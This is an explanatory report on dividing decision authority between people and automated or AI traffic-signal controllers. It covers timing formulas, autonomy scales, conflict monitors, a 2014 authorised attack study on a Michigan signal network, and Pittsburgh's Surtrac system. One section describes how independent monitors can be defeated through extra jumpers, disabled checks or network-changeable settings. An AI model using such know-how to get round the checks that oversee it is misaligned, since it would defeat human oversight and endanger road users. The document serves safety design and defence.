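# How much decision-making authority to give an AI system: the case of traffic lights

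## What a traffic signal decides, and how authority over it can be divided

Traffic signals assign the right of way at junctions, where the paths of vehicles and pedestrians cross. Nearly all of them run with nobody present, and researchers are now training AI systems to run them. This makes them a small and familiar case of a general problem with automated systems: which decisions a machine may make alone, which need a person's approval, and which it should not make at all. The problem concerns authority, meaning the right to make a decision take effect.

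At an ordinary four-way junction, most people would let a machine decide on its own to hold a green light for four more seconds, but few would let it give two crossing streets green at once. It is harder to say whether the machine should decide on its own to let a full bus go ahead of three people waiting to cross on foot, because that choice depends on the city's priorities for its streets.

### One junction and its timings

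Suppose that a main street 60 feet (18 metres) wide, with traffic at 35 miles per hour, meets a side street 50 feet wide, with traffic at 30. Hillhouse (2019), in *How Do Traffic Signals Work?*, counts eight vehicle movements and four pedestrian movements at a typical American junction of this kind, treating the right turn and the straight-on movement as one. Engineers group movements into phases. A phase is a set of movements that get green together because their paths do not conflict, such as the left turns from opposite directions. One complete run through the phases is a cycle. The cycle here might last 90 seconds:

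| Phase | Green | Yellow and all-red | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main street, left turns | 9 s | 5 s | 14 s |
| Main street, straight on, with pedestrians alongside | 30 s | 5 s | 35 s |
| Side street, left turns | 7 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| Side street, straight on, with pedestrians alongside | 24 s | 5 s | 29 s |

The split is the part of the cycle given to a phase. For the main street's straight-on traffic, it is 35 of the 90 seconds. The offset coordinates neighbouring signals by setting the delay between the starts of their main phases. If the next signal is 1,200 feet further along the main street, a car at 35 miles per hour reaches it in about 23 seconds, so an engineer who wants that car to meet a green light starts the second signal's main phase 23 seconds after the first's.

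Each green also has a minimum length. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s 2008 *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, gave typical minimums of 7 to 15 seconds for straight-on traffic on a main road like this one and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. A green that ends sooner than drivers expect raises the risk of rear-end crashes. Pedestrians often need more time than cars do. Someone crossing the main street walks during the side street's phase, and needs about 7 seconds to notice the walk signal and step off, then 17 seconds to cover 60 feet at 3.5 feet per second. The side street's phase therefore needs the 24 seconds shown in the table, even if only two cars are waiting.

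The five seconds after each green are the clearance interval, the yellow and all-red time between one phase and the next. The FHWA manual gives a formula with one term for each part:

Yellow = t + 1.47v / (2(a + 32.2g))

All-red = (W + L) / (1.47v)

Here v is the approach speed in miles per hour, and 1.47 converts it to feet per second. The driver's reaction time t is usually 1 second, the braking rate a is 10 feet per second squared, g is the slope of the road (positive uphill), W is the width of the junction and L is the length of a vehicle, usually 20 feet. The yellow gives a driver time either to stop comfortably or to reach the junction, and the all-red gives a car that entered late time to get across. On the level main street the formula gives 3.6 seconds of yellow and 1.4 of all-red. On the side street, where cars have further to go at a lower speed, it gives 3.2 and 1.8. Yellow and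 all-red total 5.0 seconds on each street, and the table uses the same total for the left turns. Clearance takes 20 seconds of each 90-second cycle, more than a fifth, so anyone who wants to move more cars through the junction will be tempted to shorten it.

Police officers standing in the road once made most of these choices by eye. Timers with a fixed sequence replaced them, then detectors in the road let signals respond to waiting vehicles, and computers later began to calculate timings from traffic data. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the later part of this development, up to recent experiments with reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward. The paper also notes that traffic agencies still use fixed timing most, mainly because it is cheap and reliable. Hillhouse, writing about North America, puts most signals in the detector-driven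 group, so the balance probably varies by country. The two types also overlap, because modern American controllers (the computers that choose which phase to show and for how long) are designed to take input from detectors, and an engineer who wants fixed timing has to program a permanent request for the maximum green.

### Six layers of decision

The choices at this junction differ in how often they arise and in how much damage a wrong one does.

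| Decision | Timescale | Harm of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Who usually decides today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which lamps may never show green together | Years; the rule applies at every moment | Side-on collisions, deaths | No | Engineers, when they design the junction |
| How long the clearance lasts | Years; the interval runs after every phase | Collisions | No | Engineers, by formula and national standard |
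| Which phase comes next, and when | Seconds | A longer wait for some drivers | Largely, in the next cycle or two | A timer, or a controller with detectors |
| Which timing plan runs | Hours for the choice of plan, months or years for its design | Delay along a whole street | Yes, though the lost time is gone | Engineers write the plans and a clock selects them |
| What to do in an emergency or power cut | Rare, with no warning | Collisions, or a delayed ambulance | Often not | Preset rules, then police and technicians |
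| Whose waiting counts most | Years | A small loss to the same people every day | Yes, if someone notices | Road agencies and elected bodies, often through default settings |

Even the top row involves some judgement. Engineers often let drivers turn left through gaps in oncoming traffic, or turn across a crossing where pedestrians are walking, and rely on the turning driver to give way. They have to decide which conflicts people can manage for themselves. No later choice should change that decision, and a separate device, the conflict monitor, checks the lamps for forbidden combinations.

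FHWA reports that well-timed yellow intervals reduce red-light running by 36 to 50 percent, total crashes by 8 to 14 percent and injury crashes by 12 percent. The case for adding all-red time is weaker, because a Minnesota study described in the agency's 2008 manual found fewer crashes for about a year and no lasting reduction. The US national standard, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), nevertheless restricts changes to both intervals in its chapter on *Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals*. Within a given timing plan, a controller may not change the length of the yellow from one cycle to the next. It may extend the all-red, but not shorten or omit it. This makes sense because an all-red that is too short can kill someone, while one that is too long wastes a second or two. The rules apply to every controller, however sophisticated, so some limits on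 machine authority at junctions are already in force and were not created in response to AI.

Machines already have the most freedom in choosing the next phase. A controller with detectors holds a green while vehicles keep arriving and ends it when a long enough gap appears, between a minimum and a maximum time that an engineer has set. FHWA suggests a maximum of 40 to 60 seconds for a main road like the one above. Because of the engineer's limits, a green that ends too early only makes a few drivers wait for another cycle.

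A timing plan is the stored set of such limits and settings: the order of phases, the green times, the cycle length and the coordination with neighbouring signals. FHWA notes that most fixed-time signals hold several plans for different periods of the day. A junction has many local settings, but FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* lists only three for coordination in most systems: cycle length, offset and split. A mistake in one of those three also affects other junctions. Agency staff often correct timings after watching a junction in person, and FHWA warns that these corrections do not usually account for the effect on nearby junctions. A person can therefore approve a change without having looked at everything it affects.

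Emergencies are an exception to the pattern of leaving only small decisions to the machine. FDOT, Florida's transport department, requires every signal to switch to flashing immediately when it malfunctions, without a clearance interval, and nobody approves the switch first. The stakes are high, but the device can take only one action, which engineers chose in advance, and waiting for a person would leave a faulty signal directing traffic. In a power cut, the signal needs a backup battery to flash. Without one, it goes dark, and drivers must work out who goes first until help comes.

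The last layer is easy to miss because it is contained in technical settings. The second edition of the National Academies Press' *Signal Timing Manual* defines user priority as relative or absolute, and leaves the choice to "locally desired outcomes". Walking speed is a plainer example. In 2008 the MUTCD recommended that engineers assume 4.0 feet per second, while guidelines under the Americans with Disabilities Act recommended 3.0. On the 60-foot crossing the first figure allows 15 seconds and the second allows 20, which leaves five fewer seconds of green for other road users. Measuring how fast people walk doesn't settle how slow a walker the city ought to wait for. Equipment can also settle such questions by accident. Hillhouse points out that the metal-detecting loops under many roads may miss bicycles and motorcycles. A controller that minimises the delay it can measure will give no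 weight to riders it doesn't detect.

### Scales for dividing authority

Engineers have long tried to work out how people and machines should share decisions. In 1951 a US National Research Council committee, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed machines as better at speed and consistency, and people as better at judgement and coping with variation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reports that such lists are criticised mainly for treating the question as one of substituting one for the other, which gives engineers a possibly mistaken reason to replace the person.

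Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the version that Cummings reprints, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then must inform the person. At levels 8 to 10 it also acts on its own, but it reports only when asked (8), only when it decides to (9), or not at all (10). Cummings describes this as mainly a scale of who has the authority to make the final decision, which is why it suits this report's question.

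Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on which one to choose. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the original paper was never meant to provide that guidance. It was meant to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not.

A single number for a system's level of automation also leaves out the differences between its functions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rated automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In a change of timing plan, for example, detectors may count vehicles with no human involvement and software may turn the counts into a forecast, while an engineer alone decides whether to change the plan. The controller then runs the chosen plan thousands of times. Calling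 that system "half automated" would not help anyone find where a mistake could get through.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a five-level scale for software that plans and carries out tasks on a computer, with each level defined by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks. A consultant gives advice while the agent leads. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or proposes something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Other papers have begun to use the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

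Two agencies could agree to "consultant-level" control of their signals and mean nearly opposite things, because two scales use the term differently. In the older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out, the AI is the consultant, a fairly modest role in which a person calls on it for help. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the human, while the AI runs the project.

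### Four authority modes

For traffic signals, four arrangements cover most of what these scales distinguish, and they correspond to levels 4 to 7 of the 1978 scale. The system can advise, act after a person approves, act unless a person vetoes, or act and then report. At level 1, the machine makes no decisions. Levels 8 to 10 don't require the system to report, and a road agency can't correct its signals if it doesn't learn what they did.

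It makes sense for software only to advise on whose waiting counts. It could calculate how many seconds longer the average car journey would be if forty crossings were timed for a slower walking speed, and the council would then decide whether to accept the delay.

Having the system act only after approval suits a new timing plan, because a plan may run for months and there is time for a review. The system drafts the plan, an engineer checks it, and nothing changes on the street until the engineer signs. The weakness is that people who approve one sound proposal after another stop reading them closely. Feng and colleagues list this "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver's role.

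With a veto, the system acts unless the operator stops it. For example, the control system might forecast that a football crowd will leave early and announce that the stadium plan will start in five minutes unless the operator in the traffic centre cancels it. If the operator is away or not paying attention, the system in practice acts alone. Cummings cites research showing that people struggle to sustain focused attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

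A traffic signal controller should be able to extend a green light by a few seconds and report it afterwards, because there are too many changes for people to approve each one. A 90-second cycle with four phases produces 3,840 phase changes a day at one junction. If each change needed approval, a city with 500 of these junctions would generate 1.9 million requests a day. An engineer can instead read the logs each week and tighten the limits where the controller has performed badly.

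None of the four modes fits the ban on conflicting greens. A system might advise engineers while they design the junction, but once the signal is running, nobody should approve exceptions, and a fixed rule works better than any division of authority. Much the same is true of shortening the clearance interval.

A mode therefore applies to a single decision, not to a whole system. The same controller may set green times alone, need approval for a new plan and have no control over the yellow. The approver level of Feng and colleagues also mixes modes, since the agent asks before consequential actions and takes all others itself. They point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. Engineers can list the consequential actions at a junction beforehand, which is harder to do for an agent with free use of someone's computer.

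### Authority, capability and reliability

The most capable system need not have the most authority. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user and treating it as a choice that developers make. Developers can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. The old fixed timer is an extreme example of the latter. It cannot detect cars, yet it has changed lights unsupervised for decades because people made all the difficult decisions before switching it on.

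Their proposed test for autonomy separates it from capability less clearly than their definition does. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help step by step until the agent reaches a set score, and assigns the autonomy level based on how much help it needed. This comes close to measuring capability. It doesn't determine how much authority the agent should have, and a single passing score doesn't distinguish failures that delay a bus from failures that injure a pedestrian.

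Reliability is a separate matter: how often a system decides acceptably under the conditions it will meet, including unusual ones. A controller could perform very well on average on ordinary weekdays and still fail during a parade or in heavy snow. Cummings argues that a routine task suits automation when uncertainty is low and the sensors are dependable, and warns that optimisation software is brittle because it can weigh only the variables its designers thought to include.

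A broken detector shows that the three can vary independently. According to FHWA, detectors usually fail by signalling continuously that a vehicle is waiting. The controller is as capable as before, but its information is now false, and without a limit it could hold one street's green indefinitely while the other street waited. The maximum green prevents this by ending the phase after, say, 50 seconds, whatever the detector signals. The fault still delays the other drivers in every cycle until a technician repairs it.

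## The conflict monitor, which can overrule every controller

The maximum green time, which limits the damage from a broken detector, is a setting inside the controller. If the controller fails, that setting can fail too, and so can the rule that crossing streets never get green together. Road agencies therefore put a second device, the conflict monitor, in the roadside cabinet. It measures the voltages going to the lamps and can disconnect the controller from them. Newer versions, sold as malfunction management units, check for more kinds of fault. *Geeking out on traffic signals* (Lopez, 2024), an article for Arizona's transport department, describes the controller as the manager of the signals and the monitor as the watchdog.

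The monitor cannot choose a phase, lengthen a green or repair a fault. Its only authority is over the switch to flashing lights.

### From a stray voltage to flashing lights

Eberle Design Inc.'s *MMU2-16LE Series SmartMonitor NEMA TS-2 MMU2 Enhanced Malfunction Management Unit Operations Manual* (2016) describes a typical American unit. The unit has 16 channels, one for each group of lamps that change together, and each channel has separate inputs for green, yellow and red. A pedestrian channel uses the green input for Walk and the red input for Don't Walk. The unit follows NEMA TS 2, the American equipment standard, whose latest edition is NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021).

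Suppose that the main street has a green light, and the electronic switch feeding the side street's green lamp sticks in the "on" position. The controller has correctly commanded red for the side street, but both streets now have green. The monitor responds in five steps:

1. It samples the voltage on every lamp circuit at least 32 times in each cycle of the mains supply, which is 1,920 times a second in the United States. It registers the side street's green as live.
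2. It looks for the two live greens in a table of permitted pairs and does not find them.
3. It times the overlap. Under NEMA TS 2 it must ignore a conflict shorter than 200 milliseconds and must trip on one that lasts 450.
4. It cuts the current to a relay. The relay's contacts fall back to their resting position, which disconnects the lamps from normal control and starts them flashing.
5. It stays tripped until someone presses the reset button or sends a signal to the reset input. A power cut does not clear the fault.

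The 450-millisecond wait stops the monitor from tripping on electrical noise or a momentary overlap. A car at 35 miles per hour travels 23 feet in that time. The relay needs current to keep the signals operating normally, so they also switch to flashing if the monitor loses power while the lamps still have it.

The monitor can recover from milder faults on its own. If one of the cabinet's low-voltage supplies dips, the monitor returns the signals to normal once the voltage recovers, although an agency can set it to stay tripped after the third such fault in a day. After a conflict, a person must always reset the monitor, because a switch that has stuck once may stick again. To help the technician find the cause, the monitor stores a record of every signal's state during the last moments, up to 30 seconds, before each of the last five faults.

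### The table of permitted pairs

For four movements at the junction described earlier, the table would look like this:

| | Main street traffic | Side street traffic | Walk across main street | Walk across side street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main street traffic** | – | No | No | Yes |
| **Side street traffic** | No | – | Yes | No |
| **Walk across main street** | No | Yes | – | No |
| **Walk across side street** | Yes | No | No | – |

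Four movements make six pairs, and the engineer permits two of them, each combining one street's traffic with the pedestrians walking alongside it. The engineer leaves out the pair made up of the two groups of pedestrians. They would not endanger each other, but this junction never gives both a Walk signal together, so if both signals came on, it would mean something had gone wrong.

The table is a removable card on which an engineer or technician solders a short wire, or jumper, for each permitted pair. The monitor treats every pair without a jumper as forbidden. With 16 channels there are 120 pairs, few enough for one person to check against a drawing in an afternoon.

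A missing jumper is much easier to find than an extra one. If a jumper is missing, the junction starts flashing the first time that pair gets green together, probably on the day of installation. An extra jumper has no visible effect while the controller is working, because the controller never shows the forbidden pair. It matters only when the controller or a switch fails, which may be years later.

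### What the monitor checks and what it misses

Conflicting greens are the best-known fault, but the monitor described in Eberle Design's manual also detects missing signals and contradictory colours, and it runs two checks for clearance intervals that are too short. NEMA TS 2 sets the minimum for both checks at about 2.7 seconds.

| Check | What trips the monitor | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
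| Conflict | Green, yellow or Walk on two movements that the card does not pair | A permitted pair that stays green for an hour |
| Missing red | No voltage on any lamp of a signal | A burned-out red lamp whose wire is still live |
| Two colours | Green and red together on one signal, for example | A single colour at the wrong time |
| Yellow | A yellow that is absent or shorter than the minimum | A 3-second yellow where the formula gives 3.6 |
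| Yellow plus all-red | Too little time between one green and the next conflicting green | No all-red at all, if the yellow is long enough |

The last two rows show how coarse the clearance checks are. The main street in the example needs 3.6 seconds of yellow and 1.4 seconds of all-red. A controller that cut the yellow to 3 seconds and left out the all-red would pass both checks. A car entering at the end of that yellow would be in the junction for another 1.4 seconds while the side street had green. The monitor enforces only the same minimum times at every junction, so the engineer's formula has to supply the right times for this one.

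The gap between the time needed to clear the road and the time the monitor enforces is wider for pedestrians. Someone who steps off the kerb just as the Walk signal ends needs 17 seconds to cross the main street, but the monitor requires only 2.7 seconds between the end of Walk and the next conflicting green. It has no camera or detector, so it cannot register a person still in the road.

The monitor also cannot detect a badly run junction. If a controller held the main street's green for twenty minutes, the monitor would not trip, because the side street would be showing a correct, steady red. A poor timing plan would not trip it either, because each display is legal and the harm comes from how long the displays last and the order they appear in.

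### Flashing as a safe state

In the United States, a flashing red light means the same as a stop sign, so when every approach has one, drivers stop and then take turns. When conflicting approaches both have a green light, drivers on both streets wrongly expect the cross traffic to be stopped and may hardly slow down.

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's version of the current MUTCD chapter, requires every signal to have a conflict monitor, a manual switch for starting the flashing mode and an independent flasher. The flashing must continue even if the controller, the monitor or both are removed or switched off, so a technician can take out faulty equipment while the junction stays in its safe state. These rules come from the edition that FHWA adopted in December 2023, with California's amendments. FHWA interpreted the 2009 edition to mean that temporary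 and portable signals should also have a monitor, although it left room for engineering judgement.

A monitor that tripped too readily would do real harm, because the switch to flashing can put drivers in danger and the flashing itself disrupts traffic. A planned switch has to come at a suitable point in the cycle, and a green may not go to red without a yellow in between. A switch that the monitor starts may come at any moment, so a driver a few yards from the stop line, with another car close behind, can see a green turn straight to flashing red. Until a technician arrives, every driver has to stop, queues build on the busier street, and pedestrians have no Walk signal. When a junction leaves all-red flashing, the manual recommends at least six seconds of steady red before the first green.

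Agencies also disagree about which colours to flash. The MUTCD recommends flashing yellow for the main street and flashing red for the others, unless every approach flashes red. TxDOT's *Flashing Operation*, the Texas guidance, recommends all-red flashing only after a malfunction, and warns that drivers used to all-red may be confused by a mixture of red and yellow. FDOT allows either in Florida. Iteris' *Process Signal Control Conflict Monitoring*, part of a reference design for connected traffic systems, has all sides flash yellow, which the MUTCD prohibits wherever the approaches conflict. In the same design, the monitor also compares the lamps with the signal information that roadside equipment broadcasts to vehicles, and stops the broadcast if the two disagree. This is useful because, as more vehicles rely on those messages, a false green sent by radio could be as dangerous as a false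 green lamp.

### The European approach

The European counterpart is EN 12675, CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), which the standards body confirmed as current in July 2024. The Slovenian edition, SIST's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), lists four main hazards: a missing red, conflicting greens, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. A major fault must put the junction into failure mode, which means flashing yellow or no lights. The controller must continuously check its own logic and must not start normal operation if it fails its power-up checks.

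EN 12675 differs from American practice in two definitions. It defines a controller as the equipment that both drives and monitors the signals, so the check is required but need not sit in a separate box. It also defines an absent signal by the brightness of the light, whereas the American unit measures voltage. A burned-out red lamp on a live wire therefore counts as absent under the European definition, even though it could pass the American voltage check.

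The companion standard, CENELEC's *Road traffic signal systems* (2018), covers the electrical requirements. The controller has to reach a safe state before the supply voltage falls too low for its monitoring to work. A voltage dip shorter than 20 milliseconds must not affect the signals, and one longer than 100 milliseconds must turn them off and begin the start-up sequence. The manufacturer may choose what happens between those limits. In the safe state, the signals can be dark or flash red, yellow or both, as long as drivers in that country recognise this as a warning to proceed carefully.

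Both standards let each country choose among classes of requirements. Germany lists its choices in a separate document by VDE (2021), and its cities can add conditions when they buy equipment. Stadt Gelsenkirchen's *Zusätzliche Technische Vertragsbedingungen Lichtsignalanlagen*, one city's contract terms for traffic signals, requires continuous monitoring of clearance times and minimum greens, with an immediate shutdown after a fault or an operating error. The city also divides the controller's data into two groups according to what is at stake. Staff can change ordinary timings from the control centre while the signals are running, but changing a clearance time or minimum green requires a special procedure.

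### How conflicting greens can get past a monitor

A monitor protects a junction only if someone has set it up, connected it and maintained it correctly. An extra jumper is the simplest way to defeat it. Technicians can also switch off some checks for individual channels, because a few older junctions have layouts that would otherwise trip the monitor in normal use. A technician who copies those settings to another junction removes protection that the second junction needs.

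NEMA TS 2 controllers compare the monitor's card with their own settings, which should expose a mismatch. If one person set up both devices from the same wrong drawing, the settings will match and the comparison will not reveal the error. For the check to be independent, different people should prepare and inspect the two sets of data, and no hardware standard can guarantee that they do.

The American unit can also miss faults outside the cabinet, because it measures voltages where the cables leave it. If an installer swaps two cables further along, or a lorry knocks a signal head round to face the wrong street, the voltages in the cabinet still look normal.

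The monitor can also wear out. Both Eberle Design and Reno A&E's *MMU-1600G Series Operation Manual* (2015) recommend testing at least once a year. In the field test described in Toronto Transportation's *Maintenance Recommendation for Conflict Monitor Check Procedure* (2012), a police officer directs traffic while technicians step the signals through every display, applying mains voltage to each forbidden lamp in turn to see whether the monitor trips. They may have to run several timing plans to reach every combination. They also inspect the relays that start the flashing, because burned contacts could prevent it even when the monitor detects a conflict. Toronto warns that the procedure may still pass a monitor that has faulty voltage thresholds or behaves irregularly in extreme temperatures.

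Some self-tests run continuously. In Eberle Design's unit, the main processor sends a pulse to a separate circuit every 5 milliseconds, and the junction's signals switch to flashing if the pulses stop for 300 milliseconds. This test detects a frozen processor, but not a card that permits the wrong pair of signals to be green together.

### An attack on a live network

An intruder who takes over the controller to cause harm is a harder test of the conflict monitor than an accidental fault or careless installation. In *Green Lights Forever*, Ghena, Beyer and colleagues (2014) studied a working network of just under 100 signals in Michigan, with the road agency's permission, and demonstrated several attacks at a real junction. The network lacked basic protections, and anyone who got into it at one point could send commands to every junction.

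Such an intruder could lengthen or shorten greens, freeze the lights, turn every approach red, give themselves a run of greens or delay emergency vehicles. They could also put neighbouring signals slightly out of step, which would be harder to notice because it would look like ordinary bad management. Ghena and colleagues cite Boston's estimate that retiming 60 junctions in one district would save $1.2 million a year, which gives some idea of how much poor timings can cost even when nobody notices an emergency.

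The intruder could not give crossing streets a green light at the same time. Any command that produced conflicting greens or yellows, or a yellow or red that was too short, tripped the monitor, which put the junction into its safe state. The permitted pairs were wired on a circuit board, so no message over the network could change them. Someone who opened the cabinet could remove the monitor and show green to all four sides, but they would have to do it beside the road, in view of drivers and cameras.

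The monitors also gave the intruder a new way to disrupt traffic. The intruder could trip one remotely by commanding a forbidden display, and a technician then had to visit the junction to reset it. If each visit took an hour, one technician would need two and a half working weeks to reset 100 signals. Requiring a person to restart the signals is sensible after a random fault at one junction, but it is a weakness when someone can cause the same fault at many junctions at once.

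Ghena and colleagues conclude that a hardware safeguard has to be completely isolated from any malicious software in the controller. They had previously studied another device in which the controller's software could override the electronic safety controls. A natural fault was unlikely to trigger that override, but an attacker could trigger it deliberately. Newer monitors may have a similar weakness. Eberle Design's unit keeps its permitted pairs in solder, but it stores the settings for several other checks in memory, and its manual describes an Ethernet port and configuration by computer. Before connecting such a unit to its network, an agency should find out which checks someone could change over that network.

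When Ghena and colleagues reported the flaws, the controller's manufacturer replied that it had followed the accepted industry standard, and that the standard "does not include security". But NEMA now has a security standard for traffic equipment, TS 8, which covers controllers, conflict monitors, communications equipment and traffic-centre software. Work on the protocol that central computers use to command controllers has been slower. *NTCIP 1202 Version 04 Annex C* (Joint Committee on the NTCIP, 2025), which sets out test procedures for the protocol's next version, was still a draft in June 2025.

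New standards do not change the equipment already in roadside cabinets. The remedies recommended in 2014 were mostly cheap: changing factory passwords, encrypting wireless links and updating software. Outsiders have little evidence of how many agencies have applied them, partly because cities have reason to keep their own test results private. Austin, Texas, audited its signal system in 2011 and kept the findings confidential.

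### Why a simple checker allows a complicated controller

The Michigan controllers had been open to almost any command, but the worst collision risk was still under control. This is strong evidence for separating the choice of signals from the check on them. To guard against conflicting greens, an engineer who wants to install a more complicated controller only has to show that the monitor will catch such a command, not that the controller will never send one. The evidence for this is the same whether the controller is a timer or a neural network.

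The argument depends on the monitor being much simpler than the controller. The monitor compares present voltages with a short list, every entry of which people can test. It does not have to predict traffic or weigh one street's delay against another's. According to Ghena and colleagues, designers of other systems can copy the arrangement if a device can reliably detect an unsafe command and override the controller. Both conditions hold for conflicting greens because the monitor can detect the danger in the lamp circuits as it occurs, and flashing is a tolerable alternative. Software shields apply the same idea to rules about what a controller may do next.

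If either condition is missing, the monitor is not a reason to give the controller more authority. Detecting that vehicles on a side street have waited too long requires a count of those vehicles and a limit on the delay, and the monitor has neither. An agency that gives a controller more freedom over green times still has to set that limit somewhere else, preferably where a fault in the controller cannot remove it.

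## Pittsburgh's Surtrac, which sets each green without asking

At some junctions in Pittsburgh, a second computer in the same cabinet as the ordinary controller decides how long each green lasts, within limits that the controller enforces. The second computer runs Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control), which a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute switched on at nine junctions in June 2012. Surtrac can revise its decisions every second, and nobody approves them. Staff can look up afterwards what it did, so its authority mode is to act and report.

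Surtrac's designers wrote out its planning procedure in full, and the computer repeats it with new traffic data. This makes Surtrac different from a learned controller, whose policy comes from training.

### Vehicles as jobs for a machine

Factory planners have long studied how to sequence jobs on a machine that can do only one at a time. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) treats the junction as the machine and groups of approaching vehicles as the jobs.

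Cameras count vehicles at the stop line and again as they leave the junction. Vehicles leaving one junction are usually heading to the next, so the exit cameras at the first also detect traffic approaching the second. Software groups the approaching vehicles into clusters, which are either queues or platoons (vehicles travelling close together). It then searches for the order of clusters that causes the least total delay, without splitting any cluster or reordering those on the same approach.

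In a simplified version of the junction described earlier, without the left-turn phases, the main street has a green light. Three cars are waiting on the side street, and a platoon of eight is approaching on the main street, with its first car 12 seconds from the stop line. Cars cross the stop line two seconds apart, each phase change requires five seconds of clearance, and the side street's green must last at least seven seconds.

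| Order | Delay to the three side-street cars | Delay to the eight main-street cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street first | 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 s | 8 × 5 = 40 s | 61 s |
| Main street first | 33 + 35 + 37 = 105 s | 0 s | 105 s |
| Side street first, with a 24-second green for a pedestrian | 5 + 7 + 9 = 21 s | 8 × 22 = 176 s | 197 s |

If there were no pedestrians, Surtrac would end the main street's green at once. Suppose a fourth car reaches the side street's stop line 12 seconds later, just as that street's green is due to end. Two more seconds of green would delay the platoon by a total of 16 seconds but save the fourth car a 26-second wait, so the new schedule extends the green.

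If a pedestrian wants to cross the main street, the side street's green must last 24 seconds, which makes serving it first the worse choice for drivers. The platoon therefore goes first, and the pedestrian waits 33 seconds instead of 5. If the calculation gave each pedestrian the same weight as a car, four people waiting to cross would be enough to put the side street first again. The 2012 version minimised only vehicle delay, so the number of people waiting would have made no difference.

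Grouping vehicles into clusters keeps the calculation small. Smith and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of steps:

Steps ≤ P² × (J₁ + 1) × (J₂ + 1) × …

Here P is the number of phases and each J is the number of clusters on one approach. With two phases and four clusters on each of two approaches, the limit is 4 × 5 × 5, or 100 steps. A program that could hold or switch the green every second for two minutes would have 2¹²⁰ possible sequences to check, a number with 37 digits. When two partial schedules serve the same clusters and end in the same phase, Surtrac keeps only the one with less delay. This shortcut can miss the best schedule, and Smith and colleagues describe the results as near-optimal.

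Each junction sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, based on its schedule and the proportion of drivers who have recently turned each way. The neighbours add this traffic to their own plans and pass on their own forecasts, so information travels several junctions ahead without a central computer. The method assumes that every junction will keep to its schedule, which isn't always true, especially where junctions are close together. The designers therefore added one mechanism that changes phases early when a queue is about to block the junction behind it, and another that stops neighbouring schedules from swinging back and forth over small differences.

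### The limits on each decision

Surtrac sends requests to the ordinary controller, which switches the lamps. They are the same kind of request that a detector in the road would send for a waiting car, and the controller ignores all other requests for vehicles. Surtrac can request that the current phase continue or that the next one begin, but the controller still enforces the minimum and maximum greens, the clearance intervals and the other safety rules, so these requests cannot shorten a yellow.

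In the pilot, Surtrac could not change the order of the phases either, so it could control which cluster went first only by deciding when to end each green. Smith and colleagues were already working on a version that could reorder phases.

These limits are less secure than the soldered card in a conflict monitor. Starting Surtrac loads new settings into the controller, with longer maximum greens and a shorter gap in traffic before a phase may end. The old settings stay in a separate part of the memory, so technicians can easily restore them. But raising the maximum green from 50 seconds to 90 lets a faulty system keep the other street waiting 40 seconds longer in every cycle, so whoever approves the new maximum is deciding how much authority to give Surtrac.

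Missing data can cause the opposite problem to a detector that is stuck on. If the link to a neighbouring junction fails, the road from that direction soon appears empty, and Surtrac would give it too little green. For the first 20 seconds or so it can rely on recent data. After that, it estimates the missing traffic from the flow at its own stop line. If its sensors or network stay down for longer, it can fall back on phase lengths it calculated earlier.

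### The first field test

The nine junctions are in East Liberty, a neighbourhood where redevelopment had changed the traffic patterns. They are 382 feet apart on average, so a queue at one can quickly reach the next. Before the test, eight had coordinated rush-hour timing plans that engineers had optimised by computer and installed in early 2011. At other times, detectors controlled those eight without coordination. The ninth had a single fixed plan, and the project gave it cameras and a radio link.

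Smith and colleagues drove the 12 busiest routes through the area and recorded their progress by GPS. They made three runs in each of four periods of the day under the old control in March 2012, and the same number under Surtrac in June. They also made one Friday rush-hour run under each system. The table gives the reductions they found, weighted by the traffic on each route.

| Period | Travel time | Waiting time | Stops | Estimated emissions |
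|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 29% | 24% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 53% | 29% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 9% | 18% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% | 31% | 21% |

The emissions figures come from a model of fuel consumption, not from exhaust measurements. The model estimated a saving of 247 gallons of fuel a day across 29,940 vehicles, or about one fluid ounce per vehicle.

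The reductions are large, and traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder. But each period had only three runs, and the two sets of runs were three months apart. The people who built the system also ran the test. Part of the gain may have come from the new equipment at the ninth junction, or from replacing outdated plans, in which case updated ordinary plans might have achieved some of it. The test can't separate these causes. It also left out crashes, pedestrians and the quieter routes.

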